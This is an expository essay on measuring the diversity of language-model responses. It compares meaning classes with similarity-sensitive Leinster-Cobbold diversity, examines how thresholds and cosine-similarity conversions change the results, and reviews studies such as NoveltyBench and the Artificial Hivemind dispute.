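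They then sampled ten responses to each of 1,100 prompts from 20 models, all now old, and counted the classes. GPT-4o averaged 2.88 classes per prompt out of a possible ten, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.76. Asked for the best car to get in 2023, GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five responses the paper prints, whereas eight people named eight different cars.

Smaller models usually had more classes than larger ones from the same family. Llama-3.2-1B, one of the smallest models tested, had the highest score, 6.74. But this variety is not always useful. On a second score, which runs up to 10 and credits only responses that are both new and good, Llama-3.2-1B got 2.81, below GPT-4o's 3.27.

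A plain count of classes is also a Hill number of order 0, so it ignores how evenly the responses divide among them.

### Counting claims instead of responses

Researchers can divide long factual responses into smaller units before sorting them. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, gave 27 language models 200 prompts, such as a request for an essay, on each of 155 topics. Some topics were general, such as democracy, and others were people and events from 12 countries. This produced 1.7 million responses, which another language model broke down into 70 million separate claims.

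They next sorted the claims about each topic into classes by mutual entailment. Testing every pair would have taken too long, so they compared each claim with the six others closest to it in meaning, and put it in a class if it matched at least one member. In a trial, 98.4% of matches were among those six. They then reported the Hill number of order 1 for each model and topic.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, was the most diverse model, averaging 2,621 effective claims per topic, more than five times as many as GPT-4o. The top 40 web pages from a Google search averaged 3,110, or 18.7% more than GPT-5. Diversity rose from one generation to the next in every model family except Qwen.

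Two other factors made a clear difference:

- **Retrieval.** Models had an average of about 940 effective claims when they answered from memory, and about 657 more when they could draw on passages from web pages.
- **Size.** Medium-sized models averaged about 910. Small models had about 219 more than that, and large models about 186 fewer.

The rise over time is encouraging, but it does not show that diversity collapse has gone away. All 27 models had already been post-trained, so the study cannot show how much diversity each one lost in the process. It also pools answers to 200 different prompts, and a model could cover a topic widely across those prompts while answering any one of them nearly the same way each time.

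Wright and colleagues checked their classes with a language model whose ratings they had compared with human ones. The classes scored 4.17 out of 5 for how well their members belonged together, but 13.8% of the unclustered claims tested should have been in an existing class. Each missed match adds a spurious class, so the totals are probably somewhat too high, and more so for a model that paraphrases itself a lot.

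Wright and colleagues also measured the same responses with a common alternative, the average cosine similarity between whole responses. This score is computed from embeddings, vectors that a model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. GPT-5 still stood out, but the effects of retrieval and size disappeared, along with most of the improvement over time. They see this as a reason to prefer classes of equivalent claims. However, the two methods differ both in what they compare, claims or whole responses, and in whether they treat similarity as all-or-nothing or graded. A graded measure applied to the claims might have shown the same effects as the classes did.

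### Classes as a special case

Miller's proof implies that sorting responses into classes is equivalent to using the Leinster-Cobbold formula with a similarity of 1 within each class and 0 between classes. The ordinariness of a response then equals the share of responses in its class, whatever the order. The count in *NoveltyBench* is therefore a Leinster-Cobbold number of order 0, and the figures from Wright and colleagues are of order 1. Semantic entropy is the logarithm of an order 1 number. Any of these studies could have used graded similarities without changing the rest of the calculation.

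Some research on uncertainty has already moved in that direction. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, describe a measure called semantic nearest neighbor entropy. For $n$ responses with similarity scores $f_{ij}$, it is

$$-\frac1n\sum_{i}\log\sum_{j} e^{f_{ij}/\tau}$$

where $\tau$ is a constant that the user picks. If identical responses have a score of 1, this equals the logarithm of the order-1 Leinster-Cobbold number with $Z_{ij} = e^{-(1-f_{ij})/\tau}$, minus $\log n + 1/\tau$. That $Z$ is Leinster's conversion from distances to similarities, with $1-f_{ij}$ as the distance. For a fixed number of responses, the two measures therefore always rank prompts in the same order.

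### What a threshold costs

Grouping outputs into meaning classes requires a yes-or-no decision about every pair compared. If the comparison gives a graded score, someone has to choose a threshold, and small differences near it can greatly change the result.

Suppose a model gives three responses, A, B and C. The similarity is 0.8 between A and B and between B and C, but 0.6 between A and C. With a threshold of 0.75, A matches B and B matches C, but A does not match C. If a response can join a class by matching any one member, as in the method of Wright and colleagues, all three form one class. If it has to match every member, there are two classes. With a threshold of 0.85, no two responses match, so there are three classes.

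| Threshold and rule | Classes | Hill number of order 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75, match any member | 1 | 1 |
| 0.75, match every member | 2 | 1.80 |
| 0.85, either rule | 3 | 3 |

The Leinster-Cobbold number of order 2 uses no threshold. The average of the nine entries in the similarity matrix is $(3 + 2 \times 0.8 + 2 \times 0.8 + 2 \times 0.6)/9 = 0.822$, so the diversity is $1/0.822 = 1.22$. If the similarity of A and B were 0.74 instead of 0.8, the diversity would rise only to 1.24. With a threshold of 0.75 and the "any member" rule, the same change would split one class into two.

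The order of the responses can also change the number of classes. Farquhar and colleagues compare a new answer only with the first member of each class, which is enough if equivalence is transitive, meaning that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. The three responses above break this condition. If A comes first, B joins it and C starts a new class, but if B comes first, both of the others join it. Zhang and colleagues compare each new response with a randomly chosen member of each class, so their result can change between runs even if the order stays the same.

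McCabe and colleagues show how much a small change in the threshold can matter. They collected 100 answers from GPT-4o-mini to each of 131 questions with several correct answers, such as naming a piece by Beethoven, and had a person sort the answers into classes. They then grouped the same answers using an algorithm that links embeddings within a chosen distance of each other. For questions whose answers fell into more than one class, agreement with the person was 0.71 at a distance of 0.05 (cosine similarity 0.95) and 0.27 at a distance of 0.15 (cosine similarity 0.85), on a scale where 1 is perfect.

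Mutual entailment scored 0.72 on the same test when a large language model judged entailment, and 0.64 with a smaller model. This method has no distance to set, but the model still applies an implicit threshold when it classifies 1998 and 1 October 1998 as the same answer or as different ones. Samples this small also miss some classes, which is a separate source of error.

### Where classes work better

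Meaning classes are easier for people to check than graded similarities. If a researcher reports that a model gave five different answers, a reader can look at one from each class and decide whether they differ. Readers can't inspect an effective number of 1.22 in the same way. They can check the individual similarities behind it, but although most people can say whether two stories have the same plot, few have a firm sense of whether their similarity should be 0.6 or 0.7.

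Sorting responses into classes also avoids penalising unrelated ideas for sharing a topic. In the earlier example, ten responses on ten different themes scored only 3.57 because every pair had a similarity of 0.2. Sorting them by theme gives 10, which is what most people would expect. Graded similarities give a score near 10 only if unrelated responses to the same prompt have similarities close to 0, and text comparisons often give higher values.

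Contradictions can cause even larger errors. Wright and colleagues found a cosine similarity of 0.94 between the embeddings of "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" and its negation. If a model gave each statement half the time, this similarity would give a diversity of $2/1.94 = 1.03$, as if the model almost always said the same thing. A mutual entailment test that works properly puts the statements in separate classes and gives a diversity of 2. Replacing "information theory" with "quantum theory" in the first statement also changes the claim, but the similarity to the original is still 0.805.

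When Wright and colleagues grouped their claims by embeddings alone, the rating for how well the claims in a class belonged together fell from 4.17 to 3.48, and the share of missed matches fell from 13.8% to 0.4%. Entailment therefore tended to create too many classes, while embeddings tended to group different claims together.

Classes seem the better choice for short factual answers, which usually either agree or don't. The case for graded similarity is stronger for stories, advice and arguments, which can partly overlap. Wright and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores partial overlap between claims. The formula also lets researchers combine the two approaches by sorting responses into classes that people can check and then giving related classes a similarity between 0 and 1, much as Leinster and Cobbold did for butterflies of the same genus.

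## Whether semantic similarity can be treated like taxonomic similarity

The Leinster-Cobbold formula came from ecology, where similarity is based on DNA, physical traits or taxonomy. Using it on text means replacing these with semantic similarity, a score of how close two responses are in meaning. This substitution may be mathematically valid, but the result is harder to interpret because it may no longer mean what it does in ecology.

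### What the formula requires

Leinster and Cobbold require only that every similarity lie between 0 and 1 and that every item have a similarity of 1 to itself. Cosine similarities between embeddings meet both conditions once the user rescales them to remove any negative values.

Leinster and Cobbold's similarity matrix doesn't have to be symmetric. Some comparisons between texts are asymmetric too. "1 October 1998" implies "1998" but not the reverse, so a researcher who scores entailment would give this pair a different value in each direction.

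The asymmetry doesn't affect diversity of order 2, because the sum gives $Z_{ij}$ and $Z_{ji}$ the same weight, but it can affect diversity of other orders. Suppose two equally common responses have a similarity of 0.9 in one direction and 0.5 in the other. Their diversity of order 2 is 1.18, the same as if both values were 0.7. Their diversity of order infinity is 1.05, whereas two values of 0.7 would give 1.18.

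### What ecologists get from taxonomy

Taxonomic similarity is based on biology that the formula doesn't use. All species descend from common ancestors, so two ecologists who disagree about how similar two frogs are can look for better evidence of when the lineages split, but no such evidence could settle a disagreement about how similar two bedtime stories are.

Taxonomic classification also exists before anyone takes a sample, so the similarity of two species doesn't depend on which other species are in the sample. Likewise, the cosine similarity of two responses' embeddings doesn't depend on the other responses. But meaning classes can depend on the rest of the sample. If a program compares each new response only with the first member of each class, it can put the same two responses in one class for one sample and in different classes for another.

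Ecologists also have more widely agreed units than people who study text. They count species, and they can measure the separation between two species in millions of years or in the percentage of DNA positions that differ. Someone studying text could count responses, claims or ideas, and a cosine similarity of 0.8 does not correspond to 80% of any particular quantity. Even so, Leinster and Cobbold call the division of organisms into species "notoriously problematic", and they do not use it for microbes.

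### The tree condition

If similarity depends only on how recently two species shared an ancestor, it obeys a rule. For any three species $i$, $j$ and $k$,

$$Z_{ik} \geq \min(Z_{ij}, Z_{jk})$$

Two frogs and a newt illustrate why. The newt's lineage split from the frogs' shared lineage before the frogs split from each other, so the newt is equally similar to both. *Hierarchical Linkage Clustering Beyond Binary Trees and Ultrametrics* (2025) gives an equivalent form, that the smallest of the three pairwise similarities occurs at least twice, and calls the condition very restrictive.

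Mathematicians call distances that obey the corresponding rule ultrametric. *Ultrametric and Generalized Ultrametric in Computational Logic and in Data Analysis* (2010) gives the distance to the closest common ancestor as an example. The genus matrix for the butterflies also satisfies the rule for similarities. For example, two *Memphis* species and one from another genus have similarities of 0.5, 0 and 0.

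Semantic scores can break the rule, as the three responses with similarities of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6 did. They can do so because things can resemble each other in different respects. Tversky's *Features of Similarity* (1977) borrows an example from William James. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are close together, and Cuba is similar to Russia because of their politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all.

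The same is true of stories. Suppose one is about a fox who gets lost, another about a fox who steals a pie, and a third about a robot who steals a pie. If the hero and the plot each count for half, the second story has a similarity of 0.5 to each of the others, and the first and third have a similarity of 0. The Leinster-Cobbold number of order 2 can still be calculated, and it is $9/5 = 1.8$. Fitting the three stories onto a tree would mean misstating the similarity of one pair, either by lowering one of the 0.5s to 0, which changes the number to 2.25, or by raising the 0 to 0.5, which changes it to 1.5.

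According to Tversky, features form a tree when any three objects can be labelled A, B and C so that A shares the same features with B as with C, and B and C share all of these too. People's judgements of lower-case letters fit a tree reasonably well, but their judgements of the numbers 0 to 9 do not, because the groups they use overlap. For example, 9 is a large number, an odd number and a multiple of three.

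Murtagh (2018), in *A Note on Local Ultrametricity in Text*, measured how closely collections of text follow the ultrametric rule. For 209 fairy tales by the Brothers Grimm, Murtagh represented each tale as a point based on its word frequencies, drew 40,000 random sets of three tales, and counted the triangles that an ultrametric allows, which are equilateral or isosceles with a short base. Even with a tolerance of 2 degrees, only 11% to 12% of the triangles qualified, compared with 14% to 15% for chapters of Jane Austen.

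These figures are low, but low figures aren't specific to text. *Ontology from Local Hierarchical Structure in Text* notes that arbitrary points in ordinary space often show very little tree structure, and that recoding the data can increase it dramatically. Murtagh also used word counts, and embeddings of responses to a single prompt might give a different result. A high score wouldn't prove much by itself either, because the condition would hold perfectly if every pair of responses had the same similarity, even though there would be no hierarchy.

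### Results that need a tree

Most of the useful results don't require a tree. Leinster and Cobbold prove that the measure is an effective number, that it satisfies the replication principle, that merging identical items leaves it unchanged, and that a diversity profile never rises, all without assuming a tree or symmetry.

They also prove modularity under the same conditions. If a collection divides into groups and items in different groups have a similarity of 0, its diversity depends only on the size and diversity of each group. For groups with shares $w_i$ and diversities $d_i$, the total at order 2 is $1/\sum (w_i^2/d_i)$. If half of a model's responses form a group with a diversity of 1.2 and the other half a group with a diversity of 3, the total is 3.43. Modularity is difficult to apply in practice because responses to the same prompt rarely have a similarity of exactly 0.

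Phylogenetic diversity measures how much evolutionary history a community represents, so it requires a tree of descent. Chao, Chiu and Jost (2010) built a family of effective numbers from such trees. Leinster and Cobbold show that this family shares all the main properties of their own if every living species is equally far from the root. Their diversity of order 0 then also includes Faith's 1992 measure of phylogenetic diversity. If the species lie at different distances from the root, the measure of Chao and colleagues can exceed the number of species, so even a tree of real descent doesn't guarantee a well-behaved effective number.

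The tree also gives Chao and colleagues a natural way to set the scale. They choose how many years back to start measuring diversity, and the further back they start, the lower it gets. All eucalyptus species are nearly identical on the scale of the whole history of life, so an ecologist comparing two eucalyptus forests would choose a more recent date. An embedding has no dates, so a researcher can still report an effective number of responses but can't interpret it as an amount of shared or separate history.

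### Similar in what respect?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman thought that similarity was useless until somebody specified in what respect things were similar. In a passage reprinted by the blog Evolving Thoughts, he calls it "a pretender, an impostor, a quack". His example was luggage at an airport, which an onlooker may group by shape and colour, the pilot by weight, and the passengers by destination and owner.

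Two language model responses to the same question nearly always share a topic, and often a length and format. Whether they count as similar depends on whether the reader cares about these features.

Tversky added experimental evidence that people's judgements of similarity don't behave like distances. Asked which phrase they preferred, 66 of 69 people chose "North Korea is similar to Red China" over the reverse. In another test, two groups of 77 people rated the similarity of 21 pairs of countries, with the order of each pair reversed for the second group. Ratings were higher on average when the less prominent country came first. Tversky's explanation is that people compare lists of features. If $A$ and $B$ are the features of items $a$ and $b$, the similarity of $a$ to $b$ is

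$$S(a,b) = \theta f(A \cap B) - \alpha f(A - B) - \beta f(B - A)$$

where $f$ measures how prominent a set of features is. The first term covers the features that both items have, and the other two cover those that only one has. People focus on the item they mention first, so $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$. An item with few prominent features then comes out as more similar to a prominent one than the other way round. The Leinster-Cobbold formula can accept such judgements, but cosine similarity can't represent them, since it is the same in both directions.

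Context is a more serious difficulty, because the formula needs one fixed similarity value for each pair. Tversky asked people which of three countries was most similar to Austria. When the choices were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49% picked Sweden and 36% picked Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, only 14% picked Sweden and 60% picked Hungary. Tversky argued that Norway made people group the countries differently, which changed the similarities.

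Some of this shift may only reflect people choosing Norway instead of Sweden. The *Features of similarity* entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications lists one replication attempt, by Evers and Lakens (2014), and classes the outcome as mixed. Evers and Lakens found an average effect of 4.75%, but no sign of a remaining effect due to grouping (0.41%).

*Similarity in context* (Goldstone, Medin and Halberstadt, 1997) may offer better evidence of the problem. It reports that people reliably judge a target to be more similar to A than to B, more similar to B than to C, and more similar to C than to A. No table of fixed similarities can reproduce these judgements, because the target's similarity to A would have to be both higher and lower than its similarity to C. A researcher can reduce the problem by asking a narrower question, such as whether two stories have the same plot, but the result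 then measures only the diversity of plots.

### What a cosine similarity reflects

Embeddings give a fixed similarity score for each pair of texts, but it is often unclear what the score measures. Wright and colleagues give an example in which a sentence about Claude Shannon and its negation have a cosine similarity of 0.94, so two texts that contradict each other can score as very similar. Such a score mostly measures the wrong thing for a study of which side of a dispute a model takes.

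*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) shows that a model's predictions may not determine the cosine similarities between its embeddings. The paper studies matrix factorization, a simple method used in recommender systems, which gives every user and item a vector and uses the dot product of the two to predict whether the user will like the item. Under one common way of training such a model, one can stretch an axis for all the items and shrink it by the same factor for all the users without changing any prediction. But stretching the axis changes the angles between the item vectors, and therefore their cosine similarities.

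For example, suppose two items have the vectors $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. They are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is 0, and an equal mixture of them has a diversity of 2. Doubling the first axis and halving the second gives $(2, 0.5)$ and $(2, -0.5)$. The cosine similarity is now 0.88 and the diversity is 1.06, yet the model's recommendations stay exactly the same if the user vectors are adjusted to match. Steck and colleagues show that, in one special case, the axes can be scaled so that every item has a cosine similarity of 0 to every other, which gives the naive matrix.

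They prove this only for linear models. They expect similar or larger problems in deep networks, which include the models that embed text, but don't demonstrate them. They also find that another common training method leaves no such freedom, although they leave open whether the resulting similarities are the best.

Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the problem comes from how some embeddings are trained. If training fixes every vector's length at 1, the stretch in the example is impossible, because it would make both vectors too long. Bouhsine notes that many modern text embeddings are trained this way, but concedes that the warning holds for the rest. Setting the lengths to 1 after training doesn't help, because the angles are already distorted.

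Bouhsine's proof misses some special cases. If the two vectors in the example start with a length of 1, multiplying the first axis by $\sqrt{1.5}$ and the second by $\sqrt{0.5}$ keeps both lengths at 1 but raises the cosine similarity from 0 to 0.5. With many vectors pointing in many directions, however, no such stretch would preserve all the lengths, so the reply seems right in practice. It shows that the similarities are well defined, but not that they measure sameness of meaning, which depends on which texts were treated as similar in training.

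Even well-defined cosines can reflect things unrelated to meaning. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022) compared pairs of uses in which a word had the same meaning. After controlling for other factors, such as the word's number of senses, cosine similarity fell by about 0.01 with each doubling of the word's frequency, so it would be about 0.1 lower for a word a thousand times as common. This is an older result about single words, but a difference of 0.1 would matter in many comparisons of diversity.

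### Diversity relative to a purpose

Leinster and Cobbold can defend the formula with their view that diversity depends on the measurer's purpose. On that view, Goodman's luggage example is not an objection, because the pilot and the passenger are interested in different kinds of diversity and should each use a different similarity matrix.

Their butterfly example also shows that an arbitrary similarity need not lead to an arbitrary conclusion. With their counts, the understorey is more diverse than the canopy at order 2 for any similarity above 0.20 between species of the same genus, including the 0.5 they used. An ecologist who preferred 0.3 or 0.8 would get different effective numbers but rank the two communities the same way. Someone who believed the right value was 0.1 would have reason to disagree with that ranking.

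The *Plasmodium* example, in which immunologists compare only the part of the genome that matters to them, has a close parallel in text. Suppose a researcher asks a model whether a city should ban cars, and half of its answers are for and half against, all in similar language. If the researcher compares the writing as a whole, treating answers on the same side as identical and giving those on opposite sides a similarity of 0.9, the diversity is 1.05. If the researcher compares only the positions taken, the similarity between opposite sides is 0 and the diversity is 2.

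This defence works only if researchers know which characteristics they have chosen. An immunologist who compares one region of the genome knows what that region does. A researcher who picks an embedding because it is popular has also chosen some characteristics, but may not know what they are. Leinster and Cobbold's argument justifies using different similarities for different purposes, but not using a score whose purpose nobody can state.

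### Functional diversity as a closer analogy

Functional diversity may therefore be a better model for text than taxonomy. Ecologists who measure it compare species on traits that affect how they live, such as body size or diet. A bat and a bird can be similar on these traits even though they are distantly related. Researchers choose the traits to suit their question and can calculate the similarities without a taxonomic tree.

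Some evidence suggests that people's sense of similarity can be built from traits. Tversky had 48 people rate the similarity of all 66 pairs of 12 vehicles, and another 40 list each vehicle's features. The shared and unshared features, weighted by how many people mentioned them, predicted the ratings with a correlation of 0.87.

A researcher could treat the parent's fox stories similarly, by recording each story's hero, problem, helper and ending. Two stories that differ only in whether the helper is an owl or a badger would agree on three of the four traits, for a similarity of 0.75. The fox's name would not count. Anyone who disagreed with these choices could see exactly what to change, which they couldn't do with a single cosine similarity.

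Choosing traits requires a purpose, which is often missing. Estève and colleagues found that a large majority of the 188 papers in their survey that measure diversity favour it without explaining why. They recommend that researchers state their reasons, because different goals call for different measures.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) applies ecology's distinction between functional and response diversity to AI. Functional diversity widens the range of things a system can do. Response diversity is variation in how components that do the same job react to a disturbance, and it helps the system keep working when one of them fails. A novelist looking for plots wants something like functional diversity. Someone who takes a majority vote over many attempts at a sum wants something closer to response diversity,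 since the right answers should be identical and only the mistakes need to differ.

One weakness of the analogy is that a reader has to judge what a story's central problem is, whereas an ecologist can weigh an animal. If that reader is a language model, its errors enter the similarity matrix. Functional diversity is still the closer analogy, particularly for scores based on named traits. A general-purpose embedding fits it less well because its dimensions have no names and the researcher did not choose them.

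### Whether texts can share descent

Responses to a prompt form a family tree. A model writes one token at a time, so two responses follow the same path until their first differing token. *Expressiveness Limits of Autoregressive Semantic ID Generation in Generative Recommendation* (2026) proves that distances in such a tree are ultrametric. The proof concerns systems that recommend products by generating short codes, but the same reasoning applies to sentences.

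This tree satisfies the condition exactly but is almost useless for comparing meanings. "I would visit Rome" and "I would visit Oslo" begin with the same three words, while "I would visit Rome" and "Try the Italian capital" differ from the first word. The tree therefore places the responses about different cities close together and the two about Rome far apart. Related species usually resemble each other because they inherit most of their traits from a common ancestor, but two responses with the same opening may have only that wording in common.

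Models themselves have a more meaningful ancestry, since developers often build one from another. *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether the differences in behaviour between models fit a tree. Its score measures the departure from a perfect tree as a fraction of the largest distance between any two models, so a perfect tree scores 0. The average was 0.015, though some sets of models scored as high as 0.12 to 0.16. This is close to a tree overall, but it doesn't establish that descent is the cause. The average would also be low if most distances were nearly equal.

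Tieman and Markou look for traces of the process that produced a text, using file compression. If two texts share patterns, a program can compress them together into less space than it would need for each separately. With $C$ standing for compressed size, their starting point is the distance

$$\frac{C_{\text{both}} - C_{\text{smaller}}}{C_{\text{larger}}}$$

where $C_{\text{both}}$ is the size of one text followed by the other, and the other two are the sizes of the texts compressed separately. If two texts compress to 100 and 120 bytes separately and to 150 together, the distance is $50/120 = 0.42$. If they share nothing and need 220 bytes together, it is 1.

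Some of this distance reflects only which characters each model tends to use. Tieman and Markou therefore shuffled the bytes of every response, measured the distances again, and removed the part of the original distance that the shuffled texts could predict. They call the remainder, which reflects the order of the text, inferred generative-process diversity because it is meant to capture differences between the processes that produced the responses.

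They calculated process diversity for every pair among 38 models, using about 190,000 responses to 100 open-ended prompts. They then compared it with how often two models gave the same wrong answer on ten unrelated benchmarks, beyond what chance would produce. With capability and semantic distance held fixed, pairs with greater process diversity shared fewer mistakes (rank correlation −0.216, 95% interval −0.309 to −0.122). The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks, although the interval included zero on six of them. Across pairs grouped by process diversity, the average excess of shared mistakes fell from 0.167 in the lowest group to 0.086 in the highest.

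Semantic distance had no clear relationship with shared mistakes when only capability was held fixed (−0.019). This suggests that two models can express different ideas and still make the same mistakes. But semantic and compression distance overlap a great deal (rank correlation 0.789), so their effects are hard to separate. Before the correction for shuffled text, compression distance was weakly associated with more shared mistakes, so the result depends heavily on that correction. The study also does not show that choosing models with high process diversity would make a system more reliable.

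Similarity based only on the process that produced a response can't measure diversity collapse. Tieman and Markou compare different models, whereas collapse concerns many responses from the same model. Every pair of those responses would have a similarity of 1, so the effective number would be 1 even if each response told a different story. Shared ancestry may help explain why two models resemble each other, but it can't replace a comparison of what their responses say.

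### Checks for a particular task

Semantic similarity scores can't be validated against descent or an agreed classification, so researchers have to test them on the task at hand. The most direct test is whether a score matches people's judgements of which responses are the same. There has been little general work on this. Estève and colleagues list Tevet and Berant (2021) among a few attempts to examine what diversity means in language research, all limited to particular areas. Zhang and colleagues later found for *NoveltyBench* that no existing text-similarity score they tried matched human judgements well.

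The wording of the question matters in such a test. When Tversky asked one group which pair of countries was more similar, 67% chose West and East Germany over Ceylon and Nepal. When another group was asked which pair was more different, 70% also chose the two Germanys. People seem to give more weight to shared features when they judge similarity than when they judge difference. Researchers should therefore ask about what they want to measure, such as whether two answers recommend the same action. They should also report how often people agree with one another, because that limits how well a score can be expected to match people's judgments.

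The test should also include difficult pairs, such as opposing statements on the same topic. In a study of opinions, these should score much lower than paraphrases. A random sample of responses might contain too few contradictions to show that a score ignores them.

An effective number depends on the similarity values themselves, so it is not enough for a measure to rank pairs correctly. Suppose ten unrelated responses all have a similarity of 0.2 to one another, which gives a diversity of 3.57. Squaring every similarity would keep the ranking of pairs but raise the diversity to 7.35. Researchers could check the scale by asking people how many different answers a pair amounts to and working back from that number to a similarity, as one can for two species. This would provide something like the agreed unit that text lacks, although people might find the question hard to answer consistently.

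Researchers can also repeat the analysis with other reasonable similarity measures, as the butterfly example suggests. If post-training halves a model's diversity under one embedding but leaves it unchanged under another, the result depends more on the embedding than on the model. Finally, they can check whether the score predicts the benefit that diversity is supposed to bring, as Tieman and Markou did with shared mistakes. For brainstorming, that benefit might be the number of ideas a user finds worth keeping. A score that passes these tests for travel recommendations could still fail them for political arguments, so each new task needs its own tests.

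## Turning text comparisons into similarities

In a similarity matrix, 0 and 1 have specific meanings that raw scores from text comparisons lack. A cosine similarity of 0.7 may be very high for responses to different prompts but ordinary for responses to the same one. A researcher therefore has to decide which raw scores become 0 and 1 and how to space the values in between. For one pair of invented models, this choice changes the measured loss of diversity from 13% to 68%.

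### Ways to convert a score

The common conversions differ most in what they put at the two ends of the scale. In the table, $d$ is a distance between two responses, such as 1 minus their cosine similarity.

| Conversion | Identical (1) | Unrelated (0) |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine, with negative values set to 0 | Embeddings that point the same way | Embeddings at right angles or wider |
| $1-d/d_{\max}$, with negative values set to 0 | Distance of 0 | Distance of $d_{\max}$ or more |
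| $e^{-ud}$ | Distance of 0 | No pair exactly, but distant pairs come close |
| Probability of entailment | Each response certainly implies the other | Neither implies the other |
| Rating by a language model | Whatever the instructions put at the top | Whatever the instructions put at the bottom |

Clipping, which sets negative cosines to 0, is usually a better way to remove negative values than adding 1 to every cosine and halving the result. Clipping changes little for responses to one prompt, because their cosines are rarely negative. The other method gives embeddings at right angles a similarity of 0.5, and two responses on unrelated subjects with a cosine of 0.11 would get 0.56.

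A distance with no upper limit needs a cut-off, $d_{\max}$, beyond which the similarity is 0. Leinster and Cobbold leave this value to the user. Using the largest distance in each sample as the cut-off can hide a collapse completely. Suppose three responses from a base model lie at distances of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8 from one another, and three from its post-trained version lie at 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. If we divide each set by its own largest distance, both become 0.5, 0.5 and 1, which gives a diversity of 1.8 at order 2. With a cut-off of 1 for both sets, the diversity is 1.55 for the base model and 1.10 for the post-trained one.

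The exponential $e^{-ud}$ works for distances of any size, and the constant $u$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. All responses look identical when $u$ is close to 0, and every distinct response looks unrelated to the others when $u$ is very large, as in the naive matrix. Leinster and Cobbold describe $u$ as "a choice of perspective". The next table shows how the exponential changes four cosine similarities when $d$ is 1 minus the cosine.

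| Cosine | $u=1$ | $u=5$ | $u=10$ | $u=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A steep curve separates paraphrases as well as different ideas. At $u=20$, two wordings of the same answer whose cosine is 0.95 have a similarity of only 0.37, so an equal mixture of them counts as 1.46 answers.

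Entailment models give the probability that one text implies another, which a researcher can use directly as $Z_{ij}$. When only one text implies the other, averaging the two directions gives an intermediate similarity, while taking the lower value gives one near 0. Contradictory statements also get a similarity near 0, but so do most pairs of stories, so the matrix for a set of stories would be close to the naive one.

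A language model can also judge similarity, for example by rating two responses from 0 to 10, and the researcher can then divide the rating by 10. Unlike an embedding, the model can be told which feature to compare, such as plot. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that such ratings are circular when the responses also come from language models, because judges prefer text that resembles their own. They add that ratings change with the wording of the instructions and the choice of judge. They consider it safer to have a model name the main idea of each response, because a reader can check that label against the text.

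### The ceiling on an effective number

Suppose a model gives $n$ responses and every pair of different responses has the same similarity, $c$. Each response has a similarity of 1 to itself and $c$ to the other $n-1$, so its ordinariness is $(1+(n-1)c)/n$. Since all the responses are equally ordinary, the diversity is the same at every order:

$$D = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)c}$$

As $n$ grows, this number approaches $1/c$ but never exceeds it.

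| Similarity of every pair | 2 responses | 10 responses | 50 responses | Ceiling, $1/c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.82 | 5.26 | 8.47 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 1.67 | 3.57 | 4.63 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 1.96 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 1.18 | 1.37 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| 0.8 | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.24 | 1.25 |

If every pair of responses had a similarity of 0.7, a model with a thousand different ideas would score no more than 1.43. A similar limit applies when the similarities vary. If every pair has a similarity of at least $c$, each response is at least as ordinary as in the calculation above, so the diversity at every order is at most $n/(1+(n-1)c)$.

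The low maximum also means that the order $q$ has little effect. A diversity profile limited to values between 1 and 1.43 can't fall far as $q$ increases, even if one idea dominates and the rest are rare. A reader might take the nearly flat profile to mean that the responses are evenly spread, when the range is just too narrow to show unevenness.

These results follow correctly from the formula, but a cosine of 0.7 may not mean that two responses are 70% the same. If any two responses really were 70% the same, a thousand of them would amount to little more than one. But even responses to unrelated prompts typically have a cosine of about 0.11. If every pair among fifty such responses had that similarity, their effective number would be 7.8, although most people would say that they contained fifty different answers.

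### The Artificial Hivemind dispute

Similarities of around 0.7 are common in practice, as a dispute about repetition in language models shows. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 open-ended prompts, meaning prompts with no single right answer, from a large set of real chatbot conversations. They tested more than 70 language models on 100 of these prompts, which people checked for open-endedness, and described 25 of the models in detail. Each model gave 50 responses to each prompt at a temperature of 1.

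Jiang and colleagues embedded the responses with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of responses from the same model to the same prompt. The average exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases, while pairs drawn at random from the responses to all the prompts had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2. Average similarities between different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two Qwen models both gave "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself". They named this pattern the Artificial Hivemind and warned that repeated exposure to it could make human thought more uniform.

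Fifty responses with an average pairwise similarity of 0.8 have an effective number of 1.24 at order 2. When similarity is measured by raw cosine, nearly four-fifths of the cases have an effective number below 1.24. Such low values indicate an almost total collapse only if fifty different ideas would score much higher.

Schaeffer and colleagues take their baseline similarity from pairs of responses to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as one that compares time to a river and one that compares it to a thief. They argue that responses to unrelated prompts would give too low a baseline, because responses on the same topic will be more alike than that even when their ideas differ.

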